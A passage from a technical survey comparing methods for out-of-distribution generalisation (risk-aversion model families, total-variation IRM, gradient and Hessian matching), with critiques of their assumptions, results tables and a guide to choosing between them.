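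Training extends MGDA to a continuous range of objectives. At each step it chooses a distribution over $r$, where MGDA would choose loss weights, so that the step improves the objectives for all values of $r$ at once where possible. Choosing the distribution this way is not essential in theory, because Singh and colleagues prove that with a flexible enough network, minimising the average objective over any distribution that covers all values of $r$ gives the best model for each value.

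CVaR uses no negative weights, so no setting of $r$ extrapolates beyond mixtures of the training environments. In the original two-bit task, these mixtures have colour error rates between 0.15 and 0.2, and every model in the family follows colour. The method can produce a model that ignores colour only if colour is unhelpful or misleading in some training environments.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST with ten training environments, most of which share one colour rule. The table shows test accuracy (%) when the colour rule holds perfectly, when colour carries no information, and when the rule is reversed.

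| Method | Usual rule | No information | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Quantile risk minimization | 67.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Family of models, $r$ set for each test | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The last row has an advantage over the others because it uses a low $r$ in the first test and a high $r$ in the other two. A user can choose $r$ this way only if they know which kind of environment the model will be used in. A user who knows this could instead keep one ERM model and one V-REx model and get 96.1%, 69.5% and 68.5%, almost the same as the last row.

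A family of models is still more convenient when users want many intermediate settings. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know their own risk aversion and that training takes more computation. The approach suits a model with many users who know their local conditions. A Pareto hypernetwork trained on the three IRMX losses could in principle offer a similar choice between average loss and invariance.

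### Letting the penalty weight adapt

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect IRMv1 to total variation, which measures how much a function changes over its domain. Image restoration methods use total variation to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. In IRMv1, the function is the risk, and the changes are its derivatives with respect to the classifier.

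The connection requires the features to be uncorrelated with the environment, so that the environment can affect the risk only through the classifier. Lai and Wang consider this assumption reasonable because training is meant to produce such features. It would hold after successful training, but not while the network still relies on colour.

IRMv1 squares each derivative, and Lai and Wang propose averaging the absolute values first. With equally weighted environments and derivatives $g_e$, the two penalties are

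$$\frac1m \sum_e g_e^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Big(\frac1m \sum_e |g_e|\Big)^2.$$

The new penalty is never larger than the old one, and it penalizes a single unusual environment less. If only one of ten environments has a non-zero derivative, the new penalty is a tenth of the old one. At the two-bit ERM predictor, the derivatives have equal size, so the two penalties are equal. Both penalties are zero for exactly the same predictors, so the new one does not fix the IRMv1 defect at low label noise.

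Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, let a second set of parameters $\Psi$ control the penalty weight:

$$\min_\varphi \max_\Psi \Big\{ L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\varphi) + \lambda(\Psi, \varphi) \Big(\frac1m \sum_e |g_e(\varphi)|\Big)^2 \Big\}.$$

Training alternates between a step on $\varphi$ that lowers the objective and a step on $\Psi$ that raises it. Wang and colleagues call this a primal-dual method, in which $\lambda$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, and report that it beats a fixed weight in most of their tests.

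The adaptation is more limited than the term suggests. The penalty is never negative, so maximising over $\Psi$ always favours a larger weight. In a standard primal-dual method for the constraint $P(f) \le \epsilon$, the weight changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(P(f) - \epsilon)\big),$$

so it falls again when the penalty drops below the tolerance. A tolerance based on sampling noise could stop the weight from growing large enough to suppress useful features. The formulation of Wang and colleagues has no such tolerance.

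Their convergence theorem is also weak. It assumes that step $k$ has length $1/k^p$ with $p > 1$, so the lengths have a finite sum. With $p = 2$, for example, neither set of parameters can move further than 1.65 from its start. The parameters therefore converge whatever the gradients are, but not necessarily to a solution.

A variant that also learns the environments has a clearer use, because it doesn't need the environment labels that PAIR requires. It uses side information, such as the date of a recording, to search for the division of examples into environments that makes the penalty largest. When the environments are labelled and the noise level is known, a constraint with a tolerance is easier to justify than a weight that only grows.

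### Matching gradients and Hessians

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, replace both invariance penalties. Their method, Closed-Form Moment Alignment (CMA), compares the environments' gradients $g_e$ and Hessians $H_e$, the vectors of first derivatives and matrices of second derivatives of the risk with respect to the last layer:

$$\min_f \; \frac1m \sum_e \Big( R_e(f) + \gamma_1 \lVert g_e - \bar g \rVert^2 + \gamma_2 \lVert H_e - \bar H \rVert_F^2 \Big).$$

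Bars denote averages over environments, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The gradient term is closely related to IRMv1, since

$$\frac1m \sum_e \lVert g_e \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar g \rVert^2 + \frac1m \sum_e \lVert g_e - \bar g \rVert^2.$$

The left-hand side is the IRMv1 penalty, with the gradient taken with respect to the whole last layer instead of a single multiplier. The IRMv1 penalty therefore equals the gradient-matching penalty plus the squared norm of the average loss's gradient. After ERM training, the average gradient is zero, so the IRMv1 and gradient-matching penalties are equal.

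The Hessian term can penalise differences in risk between environments, as V-REx does. In the two-bit environments with squared loss and a single multiplier, the second derivative is $H_e = \mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$. If the IRMv1 penalty is zero, the risk is $\frac12(1 - \mathbb{E}_e[f^2])$, so the variance of the second derivatives is exactly four times the V-REx penalty. This variance is $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ for the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor on the modified task. Gradient matching alone would not penalise this predictor, which depends on colour, but Hessian matching does.

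Like V-REx, Hessian matching can penalize an invariant predictor when the distribution of the inputs changes. With squared loss, the Hessian depends only on the features, not the labels, so it can differ between environments even if the relation between inputs and label is stable. In the regression example where $X_1$ has variance 2 in one environment and 1 in the other, the predictor $X_1$ is invariant, but the second derivatives of its loss have a variance of 0.25 across environments, so matching them would suppress a useful feature.

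The theory behind CMA bounds the loss in a new environment by differences between the training environments' derivatives. Like the guarantee for group DRO, the bound assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments, so it does not cover the flipped colours either. *Moment Alignment* defends this assumption by noting that mixtures of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. But that requires choosing the Gaussians freely, and the training environments are few and fixed. The paper later accepts that the assumption may fail.

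On five DomainBed datasets, with models selected using test-environment data, CMA averaged 71.5%, Fishr 71.2%, ERM 69.2% and CORAL 68.7%. Two thirds of CMA's gain over ERM comes from Colored MNIST. The paper presents these results as support for its theory and does not claim that CMA beats existing methods.

CMA computes the derivatives from a formula instead of estimating them. A training step took about twice as long as with ERM. The faster version needs about 75 GB of memory for a task with 65 classes, and a slower version needs 14 GB. CMA is a reasonable choice when the stable features have a similar distribution in all environments and the training data already cover the expected range of shifts.

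### Choosing between the methods

None of the comparisons in this section includes PAIR, so the table below is based mainly on each method's assumptions and the worked examples. The hardest case is one where the spurious relation may reverse and label noise also differs between environments. V-REx, the quantile method and Hessian matching can all select the wrong feature in this case. IRMv1 tolerates the unequal noise but may still select a colour-dependent predictor if the noise is low.

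| Expected shift | Training environments | Label noise | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model can be accurate in every environment | Any number | Equal or unequal | Penalty minimised among models with the lowest average risk |
| New mixtures of the training environments | A few, each with ample data | Similar, unless one predictor is best everywhere | Group DRO |
| New environments from the same population | Dozens or more, sampled at random | May vary if the aim is steady error, not causal knowledge | Quantile risk minimization |
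| New mixtures, with users who know their local conditions | Many, including rare kinds | Similar | Family of models with adjustable risk aversion |
| A spurious relation may weaken or reverse | At least two that clearly differ, and more if there are many spurious features | Equal | V-REx, or IRMX trained with PAIR |
| A spurious relation may weaken or reverse | More than the number of spurious features | Unequal and not very low | IRMv1 after ERM pretraining |
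| A spurious relation may weaken or reverse | Unlabelled, but with side information | Equal and not very low | Total-variation IRM with learned environments |
| New mixtures, with stable features distributed alike everywhere | A few | Equal | Gradient and Hessian matching |
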